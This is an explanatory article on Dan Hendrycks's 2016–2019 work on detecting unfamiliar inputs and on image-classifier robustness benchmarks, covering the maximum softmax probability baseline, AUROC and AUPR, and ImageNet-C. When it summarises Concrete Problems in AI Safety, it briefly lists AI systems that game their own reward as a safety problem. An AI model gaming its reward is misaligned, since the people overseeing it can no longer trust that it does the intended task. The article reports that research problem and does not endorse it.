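# Dan Hendrycks's robustness and out-of-distribution benchmarks, 2016–2021, and their later influence

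## Before 2016: image classifiers and unfamiliar inputs

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test data with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. Image-recognition systems often fail on pictures unlike those they learned from, and between 2016 and 2021 the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and various co-authors published several benchmarks to test this weakness. They started with a simple baseline for flagging unfamiliar pictures and later released five test sets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R. All five are named after ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that had by then become the standard test of object recognition.

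### Classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it by running it on many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then test it on pictures they did not use in training. Since the early 2010s, most image classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units.

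In August 2014, the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images, sorted into 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Most research used a smaller portion that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues had prepared for a yearly competition that began in 2010. They describe it in detail in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). From 2012 this portion had 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per class) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers did not release the test labels, so papers outside the competition generally report results on the validation set.

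The simplest score is top-1 error, the share of inputs for which the model's first choice is wrong. The competition used the more lenient top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won, and to 3.57% in 2015. A trained person's top-5 error is about 5%.

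### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁, z₂, … are the logits, class k receives

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Softmax converts a classifier's logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the top logit from 2 to 4 increases the first class's probability to 94%. The exponential function in softmax causes this jump. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of neural networks' unwarranted confidence to the exponential, because small additions to the logits produce large changes in the probabilities, so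 the probabilities are rarely spread evenly even when the input is unfamiliar.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9%. Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, a picture with weak evidence for every class can get the same probabilities as one with strong evidence for every class. Softmax also divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". Even so, the highest of the probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, turned out to carry some information about whether an input is unfamiliar.

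### What a held-out set leaves out

Accuracy on the validation set is a good estimate of accuracy on more pictures from the same source, but a much poorer guide to accuracy on other pictures, because of how Russakovsky and colleagues collected the dataset. They queried image search engines with the names of each class, in English and in translation, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each result showed the object. The labels are very clean, with five mistakes found in a check of 1,500 test images. But the validation and test images are a random split of one collection, and the training images came from the same procedure, so any bias in the search results or the votes affects all three sets. For example, the organisers report that the object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average ImageNet category, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older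 and smaller dataset.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a program to identify which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When the pictures were cropped to show only a car, the program still chose correctly among five datasets 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet tended to include racing cars.

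They then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when pictures of cars rank above other pictures. The mean score was 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others. A classifier trained on MSRC, a small collection, could hardly find cars in the other five datasets.

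These averages reflect both the mismatch between datasets and the difficulty of the test pictures. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet itself, 33.9% against 20.7%, because two of the others were easy. It is fairer to compare classifiers on the same test set. On each of the six, for both cars and people, the classifier trained on that dataset beat the average of the five trained on the others. The effect is therefore real, but the headline drop is not a clean measure of its size. Torralba and Efros worked with hand-designed image features, before deep networks took over. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) revisited the problem with deep learning and still described generalisation across datasets as an open problem.

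### Staying right and raising a flag

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Inputs from a different source or of a different kind than the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs like the training data are called in-distribution.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels learned "school bus" from photographs taken in clear weather, and then receives one of a school bus half hidden by falling snow. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is the ability to still pick the right label for such an image. If the same classifier receives a chest X-ray, none of its labels is correct. The best available outcome is that something in its output distinguishes the X-ray from ordinary inputs, so that the system can abstain or call for a person. This is OOD detection. Hendrycks (2022), in the dissertation *Machine Learning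 Safety*, summarizes the two as withstanding change and detecting change.

Labelling unusual pictures correctly and flagging them as unusual can be conflicting goals. A detector that flags a picture of a snowy bus is correct in a sense, because the picture is unusual, but if the classifier would have labelled it correctly, the flag only wastes someone's time. Test designers therefore have to decide in advance which behaviour to reward.

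### Adversarial examples

Much of the research on fragile networks before 2016 concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) raised the question of how a network that does well on new pictures can fail on altered copies that look the same. The paper's tentative answer was that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, even though one lies close to almost every test picture.

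In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation, that the networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear unit multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε times the total size of the weights. A typical colour picture supplies some 150,000 numbers, so these small changes can add up to a large one even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. This reasoning also led to a fast method for making adversarial examples, and training on them lowered a network's error on unaltered test images of handwritten digits.

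*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that an attacker does not need to start from a real photograph. It presented images that are meaningless to people but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including television-like static classified as a lion. This is good evidence that softmax confidence can be high on unfamiliar, meaningless inputs, but it does not show how often that happens. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that raised the network's confidence, whereas an arbitrary unfamiliar image has not been selected that way.

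"Robustness" in this literature often meant resistance to attack. Even in Hendrycks's dissertation, a review passage on robustness opens with small perturbations chosen by an adversary. Snow on a lens, by contrast, isn't computed against a particular network, and an engineer may care more about the average loss of accuracy than about the worst case. Researchers also studied ordinary noise and blur, but adversarial examples drew more interest, and Hendrycks began with them too. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noticed that adversarial images put abnormal weight on directions in which normal images hardly vary, and used this to tell the two apart. They conceded that later attacks might bypass each of their detectors. The dissertation cites work by the same pair among the defences that attackers "often circumvented in short order".

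### Older work on detection

Detection had a longer but scattered history. Statisticians and engineers had long known the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, the classifier should abstain whenever the probability of its best guess is below 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% sure. The rule works if the probabilities are accurate and the input belongs to one of the classes. The chest X-ray belongs to none of them, so the probabilities can't measure how likely each class is to be correct.

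Other lines of research dealt with inputs that belong to no class. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey that Hendrycks co-wrote, trace the interest in anomalies to a definition from 1969, of observations that deviate markedly from the rest of their sample. They sort the later work by what the training data look like:

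- In anomaly detection the training data may already contain some abnormal cases, as with measurements from a factory.
- In novelty detection the training data are clean and count as a single "normal" class.
- In open-set recognition the model learns some of the classes and meets all of them in testing. It must label the familiar ones correctly and pick out the rest.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closest to open-set recognition. In practice, OOD detection usually takes its unfamiliar examples from another dataset, while open-set work tends to hold back some classes of the same dataset. Salehi and colleagues complain that researchers pursued these problems separately, with little exchange of ideas, and that they use the names in overlapping ways.

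Researchers first applied open-set recognition to deep networks shortly before Hendrycks began his work. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced OpenMax, which *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) describes as the earliest such method. OpenMax takes an ordinary trained classifier and computes the average pattern of activity that each class's training images produce. It then measures how far a new image's pattern lies from these averages and lowers the class scores accordingly, leaving some probability for "unknown".

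The paper tried this at ImageNet scale, using classes from the 2010 competition that had been dropped by 2012 as the unknowns. Both OpenMax and plain softmax labelled a subway train, an unknown, as a streetcar, which is arguably not a gross error. OpenMax rejected artificial fooling images much more reliably than real objects of unknown classes. It could also introduce errors, as when it labelled a police van an ambulance after softmax had labelled it correctly. The difficulty of detection therefore depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester selects, a problem that every later benchmark of this kind inherited.

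In his dissertation, Hendrycks recalls that in 2016 there was little work on anomaly detection with deep networks, and that anomaly detection research had lost touch with mainstream progress on datasets such as ImageNet. He may not be a neutral source, since he went on to fill that gap himself, and OpenMax is a partial exception to his account. The survey also describes isolated research communities, but Hendrycks contributed to it too.

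### Distribution shift as a safety problem

In June 2016, a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley placed the problem of unfamiliar inputs in a new context, AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, explained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been speculative and that the group wanted to tie it to real machine-learning research. The paper names five problems: side effects, systems that game their own reward, supervision when checking every action is impractical, safe exploration, and robustness to distribution shift.

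Amodei and colleagues consider a model that is trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*, where labelled data are scarce or absent. They want the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their formal statement of the problem therefore includes both robustness and detection.

A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones. The errors alone are a nuisance, but they become dangerous when the model reports high confidence, because nothing then prompts anyone to check. The paper describes a medical classifier whose wrong diagnosis is so confident that no doctor reviews it, and a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. Worse, an engineer may use a learned model as the safety check itself, for example to decide whether a route is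 clear, and that check can fail silently in the unfamiliar conditions where it is needed.

Amodei and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of existing remedies. One classical approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right label for any given input does not. Researchers can then weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. A kind of picture that makes up 1% of the training data and half of the data in use gets a weight of 50. The estimate becomes very unstable as the two distributions move apart, and the method can't account for kinds of pictures absent from training because it has no examples of them to reweight. The covariate shift assumption also can't be tested without labels from the new setting, which they considered especially troubling for safety.

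*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested training a speech system whose confidence would stay accurate on noisy and accented speech. It supplied no test set, so researchers still had no agreed way to show progress. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the paper in their detection baseline later that year. Work connecting distribution shift to safety has continued, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

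### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks was then an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, working with Kevin Gimpel at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Their first paper, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), was not about safety. It proposed a smoother version of a standard component of neural networks, which later became widely used in large language models. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks describes the paper as a way to learn the ropes before turning to safety. A biography accompanying Hendrycks's talk *ML Safety* dates the bachelor's degree to 2018. Hendrycks received a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That same year, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety,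 a non-profit, and became its director.

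## 2016–2017: Detecting unfamiliar inputs with the maximum softmax probability

In October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Gimpel released a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs that needs only the classifier. The user checks the probability the classifier gives its top class and treats a low value as a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel published the final version in April 2017 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They called the method a baseline, meaning a simple method that more elaborate ones should beat.

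The paper covers two tasks, error detection and OOD detection. In error detection, the inputs are ordinary test examples, and the detector has to tell the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. OOD detection is tested on a mixture of ordinary test examples and examples from another source. Both tasks use the same score.

Classifiers with a reject option had long used the top probability in much the same way. The paper's tests were newer. According to Salehi and colleagues, whose survey Hendrycks co-wrote, the paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". It also repurposed existing public datasets, whereas earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data.

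### The score

The formula for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an input x is

MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x).

Suppose a classifier knows three classes, cat, dog and horse, and its user flags every input with an MSP below 80%.

| Input | Logits | Softmax probabilities | MSP | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 5, 1, 1 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 96% | Accept |
| Photograph of a chair | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 55%, 33%, 12% | 55% | Flag |

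For the chair, the exponentials of the three logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65. They add up to 13.52, and 7.39 divided by 13.52 is 55%.

A chair won't necessarily get a low score. With logits of 3, −1 and −1, its MSP would be 96%, the same as the cat's. The MSP measures how undecided the classifier is between the classes it knows, and the classifier can strongly favor one class even when an input is far from all the training data. Only experiments can show whether real unfamiliar inputs tend to get low scores.

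### AUROC and AUPR

The 80% threshold was arbitrary. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones, and the best choice depends on how harmful missed cases are compared with false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore score a detector over all thresholds at once.

They also avoid plain accuracy, which misleads when one of the two groups is rare. In the first version of the paper, a classifier of handwritten digits got 1.48% of its test images wrong. A detector that declared every answer right would be 98.5% accurate without finding a single error. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, which the paper cites, give a less extreme example. A test has 5 positives and 15 negatives, and a detector finds 3 of the positives but raises 6 false alarms. Its accuracy is 60%, the same as on a balanced test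 where it classifies 6 of 10 positives and 6 of 10 negatives correctly. But only a third of its alarms are correct, compared with 60% on the balanced test.

For each threshold, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives that the detector accepts against the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which makes it easy to compute by hand.

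Suppose four ordinary pictures (the positives) have MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar pictures have MSPs of 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. Pairing each ordinary picture with each unfamiliar one gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The ordinary pictures at 0.99 and 0.95 outrank all three unfamiliar ones, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 each outrank two. So 10 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

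The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of all positives found so far. Here the three unfamiliar pictures are the positives, and all seven pictures are ranked from lowest MSP to highest. The first two are unfamiliar, so precision is 100% at each. The third unfamiliar picture is fifth, where precision is 3/5. The average of these three values, a common estimate of the area, is 87%. A detector that guesses gets about 43%, the share of unfamiliar pictures among the seven.

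With ten ordinary pictures at each of the four scores instead of one, the AUROC would still be 83%. The AUPR would fall to 71%, because 20 false alarms would come before the third unfamiliar picture, and the guessing level would fall to 7%. An AUPR means little without its guessing level, so Hendrycks and Gimpel print that level beside every result. They also compute the AUPR twice, once with the normal examples as positives and once with the abnormal ones.

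They added the AUPR because the AUROC is not ideal when positives and negatives differ greatly in number. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the widespread preference for AUPR in such cases is mistaken, and list the baseline paper among 424 that state or repeat it. They prove that correcting a ranking mistake, where a negative sits just above a positive, raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but raises the AUPR more if it is near the top of the ranking. The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the positives are. AUPR suits a user who can follow up only a few alarms and needs those to be right. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing methods in general, or where a missed case is the worse outcome, as in cancer screening. This criticism does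 little damage to the baseline paper, which reports both measures.

### Poor confidence, useful ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability should be correct. Softmax probabilities can be badly calibrated. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise, which looks like television static, to their digit classifier, its top probability averaged 91%. In the first version of the paper, a classifier of small photographs averaged 98% on such noise. Top probabilities were also high for mistakes on ordinary inputs, averaging 85% for misread digits in that version.

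The MSP can still be useful for detection despite these figures, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier gave a randomly chosen real digit an even higher probability than a randomly chosen patch of static about nine times out of ten.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, illustrate the difference with a model whose MSP is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one. These numbers are far off as probabilities, since an answer at 0.8 is never right, but a threshold of 0.85 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Conversely, a classifier that is right on 80% of its inputs and has an MSP of 0.8 on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

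The distinction matters for setting the threshold. The classical reject rule treats the top probability as the actual chance of being correct. With a 90% threshold, it would accept much of the static given to the digit classifier. Using the MSP safely requires checking the scores of some labelled examples first, though sometimes a few are enough. Plaut and colleagues let chat models decline multiple-choice questions, with a penalty for wrong answers, and a threshold chosen using just 20 labelled questions improved the models' results substantially.

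They also compared 14 chat models available in 2024 and found that those that answered more questions correctly had MSPs that better separated right answers from wrong ones. The correlation was 0.83, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, reached an average AUROC of about 86%. Calibration showed no such correlation with accuracy. The pattern that Hendrycks and Gimpel found in small image classifiers therefore also held for chat models.

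### Results on images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error detection on images using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour pictures with 10 and 100 classes. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, so the ranking got worse as the classification task got harder. A high AUROC can still leave many false alarms. In the first version, with errors as the positives, the AUPR on MNIST was only 44%. That is about thirty times the guessing level of 1.5%, but many of the digits ranked most likely to be errors would still be ones the classifier got right.

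The text classifiers were mostly simple. One averaged word vectors to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and its MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 82%. For others, which sorted newsgroup posts and news stories by subject, the AUROC was 89% to 91%. For networks that labelled words by part of speech, it was 96% on newswire and 89% on tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test error detection on speech recognition, because a transcript can be partly right.

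To test OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel used examples either from another dataset or from topics they had left out of training. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | SUN, photographs of 397 kinds of scene | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Gaussian noise | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | SUN | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot, other handwritten characters | 96% |
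| Film reviews by amateurs | Product reviews | 95% |
| Film reviews by amateurs | Snippets from professional critics | 94% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 95% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel had to adjust the score for speech recognition. The recogniser labels each short slice of sound, and most slices get a "blank" label, which it predicts with high confidence whatever the recording. They left the blank out of the softmax when computing the score, which then separated clean recordings from noisy ones almost perfectly. The noise more than doubled the recogniser's errors, though a person could still follow the speakers.

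The score performed worst on weblogs, with an AUROC of 61%. The tagger gave words in weblogs an average top probability of 93%, against 81% for words in tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that weblogs are closer in style to newswire, and mark them as unusually close to the training data. The test also counts every word in a weblog as OOD, including ordinary words in sentences that might have come from a newspaper. Nobody could reliably pick those out, so the low AUROC reflects the labels as well as the weakness of the score.

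Hendrycks and Gimpel counted only correctly classified test examples as in-distribution, which also made the OOD results look better. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, and in the first version this choice excluded about a quarter of the ordinary CIFAR-100 images. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot Renaux, 2024) identifies poor separation between misclassified ordinary images and OOD ones as an overlooked weakness of existing detectors. Still, the exclusion is defensible, because it is useful for a detector to flag an ordinary image that the classifier would have got wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends leaving such images out when a test concerns new classes. However, the resulting AUROC measures only how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from ordinary inputs that the classifier gets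 right.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not expect the MSP to be the best possible detector. In the first version they mention another simple score, which measures how far the whole set of probabilities is from an even spread. For CIFAR-100 pictures against Gaussian noise, it raised the AUROC from 84% to 93%. They also built a more elaborate detector, the abnormality module, in four steps:

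1. They train a classifier together with a decoder, a second set of layers that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features. Both see only ordinary data.
2. They freeze these layers, so that later training cannot change the classifier's answers.
3. They subtract the reconstruction from the input and square each difference. The decoder has learned to rebuild ordinary inputs, so large differences can be a sign of an unusual one.
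4. They add new layers that end in a single score for how normal the input is. They train these layers on clean examples, labelled normal, and on deliberately distorted ones, labelled abnormal.

For speech, the distorted training examples contained artificial white, pink and brown noise, while the test recordings contained real background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. The average AUROC over these recordings and a set of Chinese ones rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the module. For restaurant noise alone, the AUROC rose from 68% to 95%. On digits, the average rose from 93% to 100%.

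The comparison favours the module, because it was trained on distorted inputs, while the MSP used no abnormal examples. For the digits, the module's training examples included images with added Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise was also one of the test sets. The Chinese recordings are a fairer test, because they differ from the training data in language rather than in added noise. On these recordings, the AUROC rose from 79% to 90%, a smaller but still clear gain.

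In the speech experiment, the noise hardly affected the classifier, which was a different network from the recogniser described above. It mislabelled 29.69% of the slices in the ordinary test set and 30.43% of the distorted ones, so there was little reason to expect the MSP to fall. Hendrycks and Gimpel count the module's ability to flag such recordings as an advantage, because it may be important to know that an input is unusual even when it does not confuse the network. Jaeger and colleagues would object that most papers on OOD detection promise to catch a classifier's failures but instead test whether the detector can tell which dataset an input came from. Someone who relies on the transcripts would gain little from an alarm on recordings that the network handles as well as any others, though the alarm is more useful to an engineer who wants early notice that conditions have changed.

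Hendrycks and Gimpel say they included a method that beat their baseline because they wanted to show that the baseline could be beaten and that the problem deserved more research. They meant the paper to open a line of work, and a baseline that looked unbeatable would have discouraged further research.

### Advice to later researchers

The paper ends by recommending that researchers test new methods on a variety of architectures and tasks, such as MNIST, CIFAR, film reviews and tweets, since success on images may not carry over to text. It also recommends reporting the underlying classifier's accuracy along with AUROC and AUPR, which can be misleading on their own. For example, a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for error detection, because every prediction flagged as an error is one.

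Hendrycks and Gimpel let other researchers choose their own datasets and networks, as long as they compared their detectors with the MSP of the same classifier. They argued that machine-learning systems change and that tying the evaluation to one set of them was unnecessary.

The paper's history supports the last condition. The first version used a smaller network for the CIFAR images than the published one. With the larger network, the same detection method's AUROC rose from 84% to 97% for CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise, and from 80% to 91% for CIFAR-100 against SUN. A new detector tested on the larger network and compared with the older figures would have seemed much better even if it had added nothing. Jaeger and colleagues point out a related problem in error detection. Classifiers make different mistakes, so each one is in effect tested on a different set. A change in training that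 adds some easily detected mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the classifier worse.

The baseline had no fixed test set, so two papers could both beat the MSP without their results being comparable, and researchers could choose OOD data that suited their method. Hendrycks's later benchmarks fix the images as well as the scoring rule.

Researchers kept comparing new methods with the MSP. Salehi and colleagues list several later detectors that use a modified MSP, including ODIN (2017), and describe the original as still not trivial to beat. In a large 2022 comparison, Jaeger and colleagues tested the MSP against methods from several lines of research, on data that included corrupted images and new classes. They found that the plain MSP was the best overall at detecting a classifier's failures. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) still reports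 its gains relative to the MSP.

### How unfamiliar the test data were

Most of the OOD data in the paper were very unlike the training data. They included landscape photographs and static, which look little like CIFAR-10 images of frogs. In practice, inputs that resemble a known class, such as an animal missing from the training set, may be harder to detect.

Later papers have tested the MSP on OOD images that more closely resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports an AUROC of 87% when the OOD images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and 89% when they come from Tiny ImageNet, a set of reduced ImageNet pictures. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) reports 85% for CIFAR-10 and 78% for CIFAR-100 on what it calls adjacent OOD data. An AUROC of 87%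 means that the MSP puts 13% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% in the original test against SUN scenes, where the AUROC was 95%. This comparison is rough because the networks differ from those of 2016, but the original scores probably overstate how well the MSP detects OOD inputs that resemble the training data.

Inputs that look very different from the training data are not always easy to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average AUROC for the MSP of 80% on similar OOD datasets and 78% on dissimilar ones. Handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training pictures, were harder to detect (76%) than Tiny ImageNet (82%). This can happen because the score depends on the logits the network produces for an input, and how strange the input looks to a person doesn't reliably predict them.

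The original paper's text results vary in a similar way. In the tests on newsgroups and news stories, the OOD examples were subjects held out from the same collection, yet the AUROC was 75% for five held-out newsgroups and 95% for twelve held-out news subjects. The MSP beat guessing in every setting tested, which is good evidence that it carries information about unfamiliarity in many settings. However, an engineer couldn't use these results to predict its AUROC on new kinds of input, and none of the OOD sets was built to defeat the score, as ImageNet-O later was.

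## 2018–2019: ImageNet-C and robustness to common image corruptions

Hendrycks's next major benchmark after the 2016 baseline for OOD detection was ImageNet-C, which tests OOD robustness, in this case the ability to identify the object in a poor-quality image. It consists of ImageNet validation images altered with noise, blur, snow, compression and other defects, known as corruptions. Hendrycks built it with Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University. They released a first version in July 2018 and presented the final one at ICLR in 2019.

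*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) also introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a picture changes slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The paper itself mentions safety only in connection with "safety-critical applications" of image recognition.

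### Earlier tests with noise and blur

Researchers already knew that noise and blur harm image classifiers. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, using five kinds of distortion at about ten strengths each. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. At one of the highest noise levels, the networks' average accuracy fell below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognise the objects easily. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

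A year later, Dodge and Karam (2017) also tested people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, they asked 15 people to sort pictures of dogs into ten breeds. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion, so nobody could rely on having seen a clearer copy. People and networks were about equally accurate on clear pictures, but people were much more accurate on noisy and blurred ones, even when the networks had been trained on the same kind of distortion. The sample was small, but the gap was large and the participants' results were consistent.

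Hendrycks and Dietterich review several other studies of this kind. Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on one type of blur did not prepare models well enough for other types. Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that training on specific corruptions did not prepare models well enough for others.

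These studies used different pictures, distortions and strengths, so their results were hard to compare. Speech researchers, by contrast, had common test sets of noisy recordings from 2000 onwards, and they focused more on street noise and wind than on adversarial sounds. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a similar standard for images, partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only the corruptions on which their method did well.

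### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

Here f is the classifier, x is an image with the correct label y, and D is the distribution of ordinary images. The function c is a corruption from the set C, and corruptions that are more frequent in the real world get more weight. The formula gives the classifier's average accuracy on corrupted images. The benchmark only approximates this average, because all 15 corruption types count equally in the final score. For example, snow counts as much as poor focus, even if the classifier will only be used with an indoor camera.

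They contrast this with a common definition of adversarial robustness,

min_{‖δ‖<b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a change to the pixel values and b limits its size. This is accuracy under the most harmful small change. Read literally, the formula applies the same δ to every picture, whereas attackers usually compute a new one for each.

Suppose there are 1,000 slight ways to alter a photograph of a bus, and a classifier labels 999 of the altered versions correctly. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, but an attacker who can find the remaining alteration will always succeed.

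Adversarial robustness and corruption robustness are still related, at least for noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, first consider a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, the nearest mislabelled point is about 2.33σ from the original, or 0.23 when σ is 0.1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is σ√3072, or 5.54, from the original. A 1% error rate in random noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly followed this relation, and they recommended ImageNet-C as an additional test for adversarial defences.

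The relation doesn't extend to all corruptions. In the same paper, training a network on adversarial examples lowered its accuracy on small foggy images from 90% to 73%. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) tested a wider range of changes, including rotation and partly hidden objects, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

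### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | Examples of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a small image, saving a file at low quality |

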